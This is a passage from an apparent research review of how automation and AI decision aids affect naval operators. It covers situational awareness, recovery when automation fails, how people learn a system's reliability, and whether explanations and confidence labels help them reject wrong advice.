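|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.05% |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 5.6% |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 4.9% |
| Performance after return to manual | 9 | −0.34 | 3.1% |

The evidence that automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence for its costs. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, rose in two and showed no association in four. The probabilities in the table cover only results in the predicted direction. Including both directions would roughly double them, to about 10 per cent for awareness.

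These correlations show how consistently an outcome changed, not how large the change was. Some of the awareness results were also inferred from behaviour, such as failing to check information, instead of from direct questions, which makes it harder to separate a loss of awareness from a loss of performance.

The harms seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. If this also holds at sea, software that classifies a contact should be less likely to reduce the operator's awareness than software that recommends a response. Experiments with a simulated submarine give only limited support for this.

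### Tracking contacts from a simulated submarine

In these experiments, university students watched the positions and headings of contacts around their submarine. They had to classify each contact, mark its closest point of approach (the point where it would pass nearest to the submarine) and dive when necessary. The researchers measured awareness with SPAM, in which people answer questions while the task continues.

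In *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with software that gathered and analysed information but left decisions to the participant. When the software ran all the time, participants performed better and reported less workload than those without it, but had worse situational awareness. When participants could switch it on and off, the benefits were smaller and awareness still fell. When the software switched itself on and off according to how busy the task was, awareness fell and there was no benefit.

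Losing the software did not significantly harm performance in any of the three experiments. But while it was running, participants did worse on a task that required similar information but that the software did not support, probably because they were looking at the contacts less closely. On a real submarine, someone who no longer needs to study a contact's movements to classify it may still need to understand those movements for another purpose, such as deciding when to dive.

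*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore et al., 2019) compared a lower degree of automation with a higher degree that also recommended decisions. The lower degree improved performance moderately but reduced situational awareness. The higher degree improved performance more and lowered workload, with no further loss of awareness. Both made participants worse at the task the software did not support.

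Late in the session, the researchers either removed the software or made it give wrong advice. Participants returned to manual work successfully when they knew the software had been switched off, whichever kind they had used. Those using the more automated software also coped when it gave wrong advice. The main drawback therefore appeared at a lower degree of automation than the meta-analysis suggests, before software starts recommending decisions.

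*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) tested the next level of automation. One group worked without automation, another received recommendations, and a third had software that carried out the actions itself. Late in the task, the software began to recommend wrong classifications to the second group and make them for the third.

When software made recommendations, participants performed better on the tasks it covered and had a lower workload, but they did worse on the task it did not cover. Software that acted by itself also lowered workload, and it did not measurably reduce awareness, performance on the unsupported task, or performance after participants returned to manual control. This may be because checking recommendations takes attention that participants could otherwise give to the rest of the scene.

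When the software failed, participants whose software acted by itself were less likely to notice than those who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than participants who had never had automation. They could do the work manually, but only after realising that they needed to.

A test in which operators are told of the failure would therefore miss the most serious problem, which is software that keeps labelling contacts but gets some labels wrong. Everyone in an operations room can tell from a blank screen that the software has stopped, but the display may look no different when some labels are wrong. The crew of the Gettysburg faced a similar problem with their faulty identification equipment.

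### Steering by hand and by autopilot

Automation reduced awareness more clearly in a ship simulator in Berlin. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested 16 students without nautical qualifications, half of them Chinese and half European. Each student took a 75-metre cargo ship through a simulated Danish fjord twice, steering by hand on one route and supervising an autopilot on the other. Half of the students also had a heavier load of unrelated tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number when a phone rang.

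The researchers measured situational awareness with SAGAT, freezing the simulation three times on each route to ask the students questions. Students scored lower under autopilot than when steering by hand, and lower still if they had the heavier load. Relieving them of steering did not offset the effect of the extra tasks.

Nearly all of the loss was at Endsley's third level, projection. Students under autopilot knew less about the distance to the next turning point and how the ship would change course there. Their perception and comprehension did not fall significantly overall, but they were worse at saying how many other ships were close by. This matters for threat monitoring because these ships appeared as bright red symbols on the electronic chart.

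The projection questions may make the problem look worse than it is. A person steering by hand has to know where the next turn is, but a person supervising an autopilot does not need to know until something goes wrong. The chart display also showed the distance to the turn, so answering that question depended more on reading a number than on predicting. The students may have stopped collecting information they did not immediately need, without becoming less able to understand it.

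Another result supports this explanation. Under autopilot, students were better at answering a question unrelated to steering, about what buildings and other structures were visible on the coast ahead. Automation seems to have moved their attention from navigation to the view outside, instead of reducing it everywhere. The autopilot never failed, so the experiment does not show whether the students would have been slower to take over.

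### How long it takes to recover

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested recovery directly in simulated air traffic control. The experiment assigned 204 students to one of two kinds of automation. The task resembled track management at sea in that participants had to work out which moving objects would come too close to each other.

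The lower degree of automation highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the participant had to decide which ones to separate. The higher degree resolved conflicts itself by telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet, and recorded the action in a log. Over three half-hour scenarios, both degrees handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. The participant had to notice and prevent each missed conflict.

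Participants with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, but the share they resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. They also intervened less often than participants with the lower degree when two aircraft would have passed safely.

A 12-second delay matters more for some threats than for others. A cargo ship at 12 knots covers about 75 metres in that time, so the delay would rarely affect a decision about a cable, whereas a missile at 300 metres a second covers 3.6 kilometres.

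Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situational awareness, so the delay is not direct evidence that awareness fell. Participants with the lower degree of automation were already comparing pairs of aircraft as part of their normal work. They may have found the missed conflicts sooner because they were in the habit of looking, even if both groups understood the traffic equally well. No group worked without automation in these scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether either degree of automation slowed recovery compared with manual work.

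Under both kinds of automation, participants were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they reported higher workload or fatigue. The task paused every three minutes so they could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement on ten-point scales. The odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.75 times lower when a participant's workload was one point above their own average, and 1.40 times lower when their fatigue was. These results suggest that too much work can impair recovery as well as too little, so reducing the automation to keep an operator engaged could make recovery worse on a busy watch.

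Participants who trusted the system more recovered better, the opposite of what the group had found in an earlier experiment with the higher degree of automation. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these participants may have learned to predict when the system would fail. The conflicting results make it hard to justify a simple rule, such as warning operators whenever their trust rises.

### An aid that some trainees relied on too much

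An aid can also harm performance without making any judgement about a contact. Salamon, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, studied beginners learning to read a sonar display called a time-bearing plot. The plot shows a sound's direction on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, with the newest data at the top. North is in the middle and south is at both edges. To point at a ship, the operator has to convert its position on the plot into a direction in the surrounding sea, allowing for their own submarine's heading.

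Eighty-one participants stood in a virtual submarine control room and pointed to where a ship was now and where it had been 20 seconds earlier. They used the ordinary plot for the first 40 trials. In the next 40, about half the participants also saw a transparent version of the plot wrapped around them, so that the sonar line appeared in the ship's true direction. In the last 40, everyone used the ordinary plot again and received no feedback.

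The overlay helped most when the submarine was not heading north, because the ordinary plot then did not line up with what was ahead. On these trials, participants with the overlay pointed about 20 degrees more accurately than those without it. After it disappeared, they were about 14 degrees less accurate than participants who had never used it.

Eye tracking showed that the loss was concentrated among participants who had looked less at the ordinary plot while using the overlay. They did much worse afterwards, while those who had kept looking at the plot did as well as participants without the aid. The overlay contained no errors, so participants could reasonably ignore the plot during the task, but this was a poor way to learn to read it.

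This does not prove that telling trainees to look at both displays would prevent the problem. The researchers divided the group after the experiment, so people who looked at the plot more may also have differed in other ways. When the analysis also accounted for scores on a mental rotation test, the link between looking at the plot and later accuracy remained significant on the easier trials but not on the harder ones.

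The 14-degree loss may also be an overestimate. Salamon and colleagues analysed only participants who had performed better than chance during the middle phase, which excluded 13 of the 40 people without the overlay but only three of the 41 with it. The group without the overlay therefore lost many more of its weakest members, which probably raised its average in the final comparison.

Even so, the experiment shows that a person can perform well with a display and learn little from it. A navy that trains sonar operators only with such an aid would need to test them without it before relying on them to work unaided.

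### Sharing information between consoles

Better displays can also raise awareness. In a submarine control room, different people operate the sonar, the periscope cameras and the consoles for *target motion analysis*, which estimates a contact's range, course and speed from changes in its bearing. In many systems, information stays on the console that produced it, so an analyst who needs to know how fast a bearing is changing may have to ask the sonar operator and wait.

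Researchers from the University of Western Australia and the Australian defence department compared this arrangement with one that shared information across consoles. In their experiment, reported in *The Impact of Information Integration in a Simulation of Future Submarine Command* (2021), 16 teams of six novices combined sensor data into a picture of the surrounding contacts. In some teams, each operator's console displayed mostly that operator's own data. In the others, it also displayed what the operator needed from the rest of the team, including a colleague's classification of a contact.

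Teams with shared information built a more accurate picture, and their members had better situational awareness and lower workload. Michailovs, Pond and colleagues (2019) explain in the slides for an earlier presentation of the work, *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, that the accuracy score measured errors in the contacts' positions and penalised delay. Errors about a nearby warship counted more than errors about a distant merchant ship, so a team could not score well by tracking only the easy contacts.

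The opposite result was plausible. Crowded consoles might have distracted people, and operators who no longer had to ask for information might have talked less about which contacts mattered. Spoken reports can let everyone in the room hear that two sources disagree.

In a second experiment, Michailovs and colleagues tested 16 teams of five with a heavier workload and revised displays. Sharing information improved awareness again, but the researchers could not reproduce all of the effects on team performance or all of the reductions in self-rated workload. Because they had changed both the task and the displays, it is unclear which change was responsible for the different results.

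In the model of automation stages, moving data between consoles also counts as automation, since software gathers information that people used to request. Yet awareness rose in these experiments and fell in those of Chen and colleagues, probably because the two kinds of software removed different work. Sharing data removed waiting and asking but left the analyst to interpret the contact's movements. Chen's software did some of the analysis, which gave participants less reason to study those movements. No experiment here compared the two approaches with the same participants and task, so this explanation still needs testing.

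Shared displays can also spread a mistake, as the false "F-14" label did on the Vincennes. If a display shows the measurements behind a judgement, other people can check the judgement instead of just repeating it.

### Would trained crews respond in the same way?

Almost all of these results come from students or other novices. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces. Müller-Plath and colleagues are more confident that students are a fair substitute, because their earlier research on navigation found no systematic differences between students and professionals. But that research did not cover threat monitoring, where experience of how hostile and harmless ships behave could matter a great deal.

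The best-known test with experts found no trade-off, but it came from nuclear power. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed crews in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on a pressure relief system, either without automation or with software that provided one of three degrees of it. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than the others, and their measured awareness was better.

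Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the software did not. The lumberjack effect predicts trouble when the software itself fails, as when a classifier is wrong. An operator with working software should be able to manage a broken valve, and a naval operator with a good classifier may likewise cope well with a faulty radar. They also object that the awareness test asked which plant measurements were important, not what their current values were, so an operator could answer correctly without knowing whether a valve was open.

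Both objections are strong. A third, weaker objection comes from Wickens and colleagues, who think more weight should have gone to the crews' own reports that they had more trouble staying involved as automation increased. Self-ratings of awareness often disagree with direct tests, so these reports are more a reason for further study than evidence that awareness fell. There were also only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a moderate drop in awareness.

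In a response to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning question predictions from simple experiments more broadly. They argue that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can reliably predict from general rules, so they prefer to develop design principles from studies of complex work. Their argument is a good reason not to apply a correlation from student experiments to a warship, but it does not show that automation leaves a warship crew's situational awareness intact.

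Evidence from naval personnel could narrow the disagreement, but there is little of it. Michailovs and colleagues tested one team of six Australian naval personnel alongside the novices. This helped check that the simulation suited experts, but one team is too small a sample to show how automation or shared displays affect crews in general.

Unlike students, trained operators know what normal traffic looks like, have practised manual methods for years and work with colleagues who may notice a mistake. These advantages could reduce the loss of awareness and make recovery faster.

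Other differences could make the problem worse at sea. The students had learned the manual task only hours before they had to return to it, so their skills had no time to fade. In the air traffic experiment, the automation missed one conflict in five, which gave participants regular practice in noticing failures. An operator whose software has worked for six months may be much less prepared. The student results are therefore a good reason for a navy to test its own crews for lost awareness and slow recovery, but they cannot reliably predict how large either effect would be.

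## Can operators tell when the system's advice is wrong?

Operators can often tell that a system has become much less reliable, but they tend to notice slowly, and only if they find out afterwards whether its advice was right. Spotting a particular piece of wrong advice is a separate problem, and it is easier when the errors coincide with something the operator can see, such as bad weather. The naval personnel who searched sonar images without feedback accepted about a quarter of the wrong cues.

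### Learning from each result

The most detailed evidence on how people learn how reliable automation is comes from three experiments with students at the University of Western Australia. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) reported two of them in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed all three in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* They excluded 20 of the 260 participants who did not seem to be making a real effort to judge reliability, so the results may overstate how well students in general judge it.

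Participants used written rules to sort a highlighted contact into one of six types, such as cargo vessel, and rated their confidence. Next, they saw the software's classification and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer, and participants moved a slider to estimate the probability that the software would be right about the next contact. The software's reliability changed without warning.

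| Experiment | Contacts | Share of automated advice that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 contacts, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 contacts |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 contacts, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

On average, estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the real changes and never fully caught up. The latest result strongly influenced the estimates, although in these experiments it did not help predict the next one.

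Participants who had seen the software perform badly also still rated it lower after its reliability recovered. Their caution may be reasonable, since software that has failed once without warning may do so again, but it could lead operators to reject good advice. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found something similar with an aid for identifying colours. Trust fell when the aid became less reliable, but it also fell in a group whose aid began at 50 per cent reliability and improved.

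Participants accepted more advice when they thought the software was more reliable than themselves. After a period of low reliability, however, their acceptance of advice matched their estimates of reliability less closely. So an operator may know roughly how reliable a system is and still not act on that knowledge.

### The delta rule

A simple formula called the *delta rule* describes much of this learning:

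new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, a, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. If a is 0.1 and the old estimate is 90 per cent, correct advice raises the estimate to 91 per cent and wrong advice lowers it to 81 per cent. Wrong advice has nine times the effect because it is further from what the person expected.

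Now suppose the software's reliability falls from 90 to 30 per cent. The gap between the expected estimate and the true figure shrinks by a tenth with each case, so after n cases the expected estimate is:

30 + 60 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate is still about 51 per cent after ten cases and 37 per cent after twenty, and it takes 24 cases to come within five points of the true value. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but make the estimate fluctuate more. With a rate of 0.5, one mistake would cut an estimate of 90 per cent to 45 per cent.

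Giving recent results extra weight may be better than weighting all results equally, though it can look irrational. An operator who had seen 1,000 classifications, 900 of them correct, and weighted them all equally would hardly react to a sudden failure. If only three of the next ten were correct, the operator's estimate of the system's accuracy would fall from 90 to just over 89 per cent. An enemy who had begun to jam the ship's sensors would benefit from that slow reaction.

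### Fast and slow learners

Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how people might form their estimates. The best overall was a "two-kernel" delta rule, in which a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. The person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the gap between them gets too large.

In the group whose software dropped to 30 per cent, the slow learning rate averaged 0.04, the fast rate averaged 0.31, and the gap needed for a switch averaged 29 percentage points. The table applies these averages to an invented run of results.

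| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| After one wrong answer | 86% | 62% | 24 | 86% |
| After a second wrong answer | 83% | 43% | 40 | 43% |
| After one right answer | 84% | 61% | 23 | 84% |

One mistake barely lowers a person's confidence in the software here, but two in a row make it seem broken, and a single correct answer restores most of the confidence. A person who learns this way would react quickly to a real breakdown but could also overreact to two mistakes that occurred in a row by chance.

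The two-kernel model fitted best in seven of the eight groups and came second in the other, where one unusual participant changed the result. Individuals differed much more than these group results suggest. For 83 per cent of participants, one model or another was clearly the best fit. Among these participants, the share best fitted by either version of the delta rule ranged from 26 to 61 per cent, depending on the group. Others seemed to keep their estimate until they had enough evidence of a change, then revise it in one step. At most 9 per cent of any group gave all past results equal weight.

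In the group whose software's accuracy dropped only from 90 to 70 per cent, a model with no learning best described 47 per cent of participants. Those participants may have missed the change or not bothered to track it. Either way, a navy could not assume that everyone on watch would notice a decline of that size.

### Noticing a small decline

An experiment outside the maritime field measured how far an automated aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. After a training period, the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked its answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

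The fitted model gives these probabilities that a typical participant would have reported a decline within 100 cases:

| Actual decline | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that people needed a larger decline before reporting it when the aid had started at 90 per cent reliability. Reliability had to fall by 4.6 percentage points for an even chance that people would report the decline within 100 cases, compared with 2.5 points when the aid had started at 75 per cent. The researchers suggest that good early performance leads people to dismiss later errors as chance.

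But the top row of the table shows that people with the less reliable aid were also far more likely to report a decline that had not happened. In signal detection terms, they had a lower threshold for reporting. People with the better aid were better at telling a decline from no decline, probably because a fall from 90 to 80 per cent doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 75 to 65 per cent increases it by only two-fifths.

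Time mattered more than the starting level of reliability. The model predicts that within only 20 cases, reliability would have to fall by 16 to 18 points for participants to have an even chance of reporting the decline, which is a larger drop than the experiment tested. These participants also knew they should look for a decline, whereas an operator busy with contacts may not be looking for one.

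### Knowing when advice will be wrong

In the vessel classification experiments, the software's mistakes were unrelated to the type of vessel or anything else on the display, so participants could learn how often it was wrong but not when. Errors by real detectors are more predictable, because fog, rough water and distance all make them more likely.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested whether people could use such a pattern. They recruited 98 students and analysed the results of 93. Each student viewed 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and decided whether each was a warship or a merchant ship and which of eight directions it was heading. A talking system called SAM gave an answer, which the student accepted or replaced. The correct answer then appeared.

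SAM was right half the time. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It also did better at close range. Judging by the published percentages, in haze it was right about every near ship and wrong about every distant one. A student who worked out this pattern could have predicted every mistake. The researchers had told students that SAM struggled in haze and did worst in fog, especially at long range.

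The experiment tested the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, which holds that people's trust depends on how well they can predict a system's mistakes. If that is right, a mediocre system with predictable errors could be easier to use well than a better one whose errors are hard to predict.

The students heard one of three voices. One was flat, and another rose and fell at random. In the third, the pitch fell when an answer was right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part was wrong. The measure of correct reliance was d′, calculated from how often students accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

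| SAM's voice | Correct reliance (d′) | Confidence in accepted advice (1 to 7) | Correlation between stated trust and correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.06 | 4.99 | 0.22 |
| Random rises and falls | 2.16 | 4.97 | 0.00 |
| Rises on wrong answers | 4.54 | 5.79 | 0.57 |

Someone who accepted about 85 per cent of right advice and 15 per cent of wrong advice would have a d′ of 2.06, while someone who accepted about 99 and 1 per cent would have a d′ of 4.54. Students who heard the informative voice also improved between the first 16 ships and the last 16. Students who heard the other voices showed little or no evidence of improvement, even though they saw the same weather and got the same feedback.

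A message about the particular answer therefore helped much more than a general warning about fog. The students could have just listened for the rising pitch, so this doesn't show that the voice taught them the weather pattern. The signal also marked SAM's mistakes more exactly than any real classifier could mark its own. SAM's pitch rose on every wrong part and on nothing else, and because there were only two classes of ship, a rising "merchant" effectively meant "warship".

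Making SAM seem more human did not help students rely on it correctly. They rated both expressive voices as more humanlike than the flat one, but the random voice did not improve correct reliance. Showing SAM as a humanlike robot rather than a camera lens also made no difference. The picture comparison was weak, though, because students who saw only one picture rated the robot no more humanlike than the lens. A separate group of 17 people who saw both noticed the difference.

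### When the truth arrives late or never

In all these experiments, participants could check the system's answers as they went. At sea, the truth about a contact may take months to emerge, as it did with the Fitburg, and most ships an operator dismisses as harmless never get a closer look.

Infrequent feedback makes learning much slower. Suppose an operator with a learning rate of 0.1 finds out the truth about one contact in ten. If the system's reliability fell from 90 to 30 per cent, the operator would still estimate it at about 51 per cent after 100 contacts. With feedback on every contact, the operator would reach that estimate after ten.

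Operators also hear about the system's false alarms more often than its misses, because patrols mostly go to contacts that somebody has flagged. If the system labels a smuggler's boat harmless and nobody stops it, the operator may count the case as a success. Even an inspection can mislead, because a crew that sees a patrol coming may throw its cargo overboard.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from another field where users lack this information. Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The software does not display that 18 per cent figure, so the officials probably don't know it.

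The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first covers all the assessments, many of which may be correct classifications of low-risk prisoners. Officials may also supervise high-risk prisoners more closely and so prevent some offences, just as a patrol may deter a ship from doing what the software predicted. An official who never sees the outcomes cannot tell these explanations apart.

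Without feedback, people have to judge advice by other means, such as whether it fits what they already believe. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which people followed a ship collision-avoidance aid less often when its advice went against the steering procedure they had learned, although following the aid gave better results. An experienced operator's expectations are probably a better guide than a student's, but they are least useful against an enemy who does something new.

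### Less time to judge

Time pressure worsens people's own judgement, which gives them more reason to rely on the system and less chance to catch its mistakes. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people answered correctly 90.4 per cent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high time pressure. Most of the extra errors were missed targets. The automated aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it.

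Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that an aid did help in a different task. They asked 129 people whether two photographs, which disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

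The system improved accuracy at every speed, and most when people had the least time. But on average, people with the system did worse than the system would have done alone. They rejected some of its correct answers, and their accuracy fell whenever it was wrong. Participants were not significantly more likely to accept its mistakes under the greatest time pressure, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

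Operators under pressure are sensible to rely more on a good system, but those who have learned to do this during busy periods may also do it during an attack, when jamming has made the system less reliable.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to protect operators' judgement is to have them decide before they see the system's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty, with advice from a fictitious AI system. The advice was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement.

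Agudo and colleagues think the advice acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. They also describe an experiment on food choices in which people who answered before seeing the advice performed better and followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed it sometimes.

A person who judges before seeing the system's advice may defend that judgement even when the advice is correct, and Hua's participants, who always answered first, did worse than the system alone. Judging first also takes time, because an operator who has to classify every contact before seeing the software's label does all the manual work as well as the checking. That defeats much of the purpose of the software. It would be more practical to ask for an independent judgement only on decisions where a mistake could be disastrous, such as calling an aircraft hostile.

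### Stated trust and correct reliance

Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance suggests that asking operators whether they trust a system can be a poor substitute for testing whether they rely on it correctly. In the periscope experiment, students who said they trusted SAM more also relied on it more accurately when its voice carried useful information. When the voice was random, their stated trust did not correlate with how accurately they relied on it.

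*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports similar findings for US Army aviators. The 17 active-duty participants managed four simulated tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Their stated trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it, and they used it about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher.

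With only 17 aviators, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Each trial lasted about five minutes, which may have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference in reliability. How much they used the automation also doesn't show whether they used it correctly. They performed better the more they used it, so heavy use may have been a good choice at both reliability levels.

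*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., September 2026) surveyed seafarers and measured only their attitudes. The survey collected 66 complete responses, about half from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents looked at two simulated encounters between ships, one simple and one crowded, and then at an AI assistant's recommendations for avoiding a collision.

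The operators were cautiously positive about the assistant. They tended to disagree that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on whether they could trust it. Their trust was about the same in both encounters and did not clearly differ by age or experience. In written comments, they worried about faulty sensors, false satellite positions and junior officers losing skills, and one feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself".

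These comments show that seafarers know about the risk of overreliance, but not whether they would avoid it. The assistant never gave wrong advice, so nobody had the chance to accept or reject a mistake. Respondents' assessments were also mostly correct before they saw the advice, and they said it seldom changed what they intended to do. To measure correct reliance, the researchers would have needed to include some wrong recommendations and count how many of those the officers rejected and how many of the right ones they accepted.

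## Do explanations, confidence ratings and other design changes reduce errors?

Explanations help people accept more of a system's correct advice. But in the experiments closest to threat monitoring, they mostly did not help people reject more of its wrong advice, so they reduce disuse more than misuse. Confidence ratings have made little difference so far. The best evidence from trained sonar operators supports inserting artificial targets to keep them alert, an older measure that does not depend on AI.

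### Showing how the system reached its advice

*Transparency* is how far a system shows what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested transparency with 193 novices, mostly students. Each participant chose 120 times between two uncrewed vehicles for a search mission, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Each time, software recommended one vehicle, and the participant could accept or reject the advice.

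Both displays showed how the software scored each vehicle. The more transparent one also showed which route hazards, such as thunderstorms, the software had counted and how much each had changed the score. The software's errors came from overlooking a hazard or miscalculating its effect, so participants could find these errors by comparing the more transparent display with the map.

When the advice was right, participants responded correctly 94 per cent of the time with the more transparent display and 88 per cent with the plainer one. With the more transparent display, they also took less time over a correct decision (13.5 seconds instead of 18) and rated their workload slightly lower. A correct response meant both accepting the advice and judging whether the information behind it was accurate, so some of the gain may come from better checking rather than greater acceptance.

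The software was reliable in 90 per cent of missions for half the participants and in 65 per cent for the others. With the plainer display, participants using the less reliable software responded correctly to right advice less often than those using the more reliable software. This difference disappeared with the more transparent display.

Transparency did not have the same benefit when the advice was wrong. Participants using the more reliable software rejected 65 per cent of its wrong advice with the more transparent display and 67 per cent with the plainer one. Participants using the less reliable software with the more transparent display rejected 76 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check an explanation less closely when they expect the advice to be right. However, the experiment did not track where participants looked, so they may instead have studied the explanation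 without understanding it.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which 131 students used software that was right 75 per cent of the time. Students saw either a full explanation or a much sparser display. With the full explanation, they accepted more of the correct advice (by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations) but did not reject more of the wrong advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more.

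### Why people agree more

An explanation can make people better at judging advice and also more inclined to agree with it. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, found both effects in a task much closer to threat monitoring. Twenty-seven civilian staff of Australia's defence research organisation, with little or no experience of the work, identified contacts around a simulated ship as friendly, neutral or suspect.

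Software used data from sensors aboard an uncrewed aircraft to recommend an identity, and was right 70 per cent of the time. The basic display used colours to show whether each of three kinds of evidence suggested a threat. A second display added written reasons, and a third added both reasons and projections.

| | Basic display | With reasons | With reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 84% | 94% | 98% |
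| Wrong advice rejected | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Time to reject wrong advice | 26 s | 33 s | 33 s |
| Ability to tell right from wrong advice (d′) | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |

Participants identified about 93 per cent of contacts correctly with the fullest display and 84 per cent with the basic one. All of this gain came from accepting correct advice more often. Differences in how often they rejected wrong advice were not statistically significant, but each person saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

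Someone with a d′ of 2.66 and no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 91 per cent of correct advice and reject about 91 per cent of wrong advice. Chan's participants were biased towards agreeing, so being better at telling correct advice from wrong led them to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice. This does little harm if all mistakes are equally serious and most advice is correct. It is more dangerous if the software is nearly always right about harmless ships but sometimes classifies a threat as harmless.

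The kind of error probably matters too. Chan's software made mistakes because it lacked data from the ship's own radar and from AIS. Its explanation could accurately describe what the aircraft's sensors had found and still support the wrong answer, so participants had to look elsewhere on the screen to catch the mistake. A warning about conflicting data from another sensor might have helped more than a fuller explanation. But in the vehicle experiments, the explanation exposed the errors and people still caught no more of them.

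Chan also describes a 2014 experiment by Helldin in which defence personnel classified targets. Transparency improved their performance whether the software was right or wrong, but decisions took longer and workload rose.

### Explanations, awareness and workload

Designers can also explain a system before people start using it. In the first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students used an aid that recommended which way to turn to avoid another ship. The researchers had changed the aid to take account of the rule favouring right turns, and told the students so. Students followed 72 per cent of its correct advice to turn, compared with 66 per cent in an earlier study. They followed 68 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier study.

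This is one of the few results in which people rejected more wrong advice, but the evidence is weak. The aid and the instructions changed together, and the comparison was with different students in an earlier study. The paper also gives two figures for how often the earlier group followed advice to turn left, 48 and 63 per cent. The new group followed it 61 per cent of the time, so it is unclear whether the explanation made students more willing to follow advice that went against the rule.

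The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on transparency. Nine measured situational awareness and found either an improvement or no effect. Workload rose in only two of the 17. These results are encouraging, but 12 of the experiments used people who were not experts in the task. Just over half of the experiments were military, and none came from maritime surveillance.

In one simulator experiment in the review, licensed nuclear plant operators rated their awareness higher when the software reported what had failed and why, but not when it reported only what had failed. In another, operators noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less information when they used separate displays that showed the software's activities. A naval operator may likewise spend less time looking at the contacts if the explanation of a threat score appears on a separate screen.

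### Showing how confident the system is

The 2024 vehicle experiment also tested confidence labels. About half the students saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. Overall, they did no better than students without the labels.

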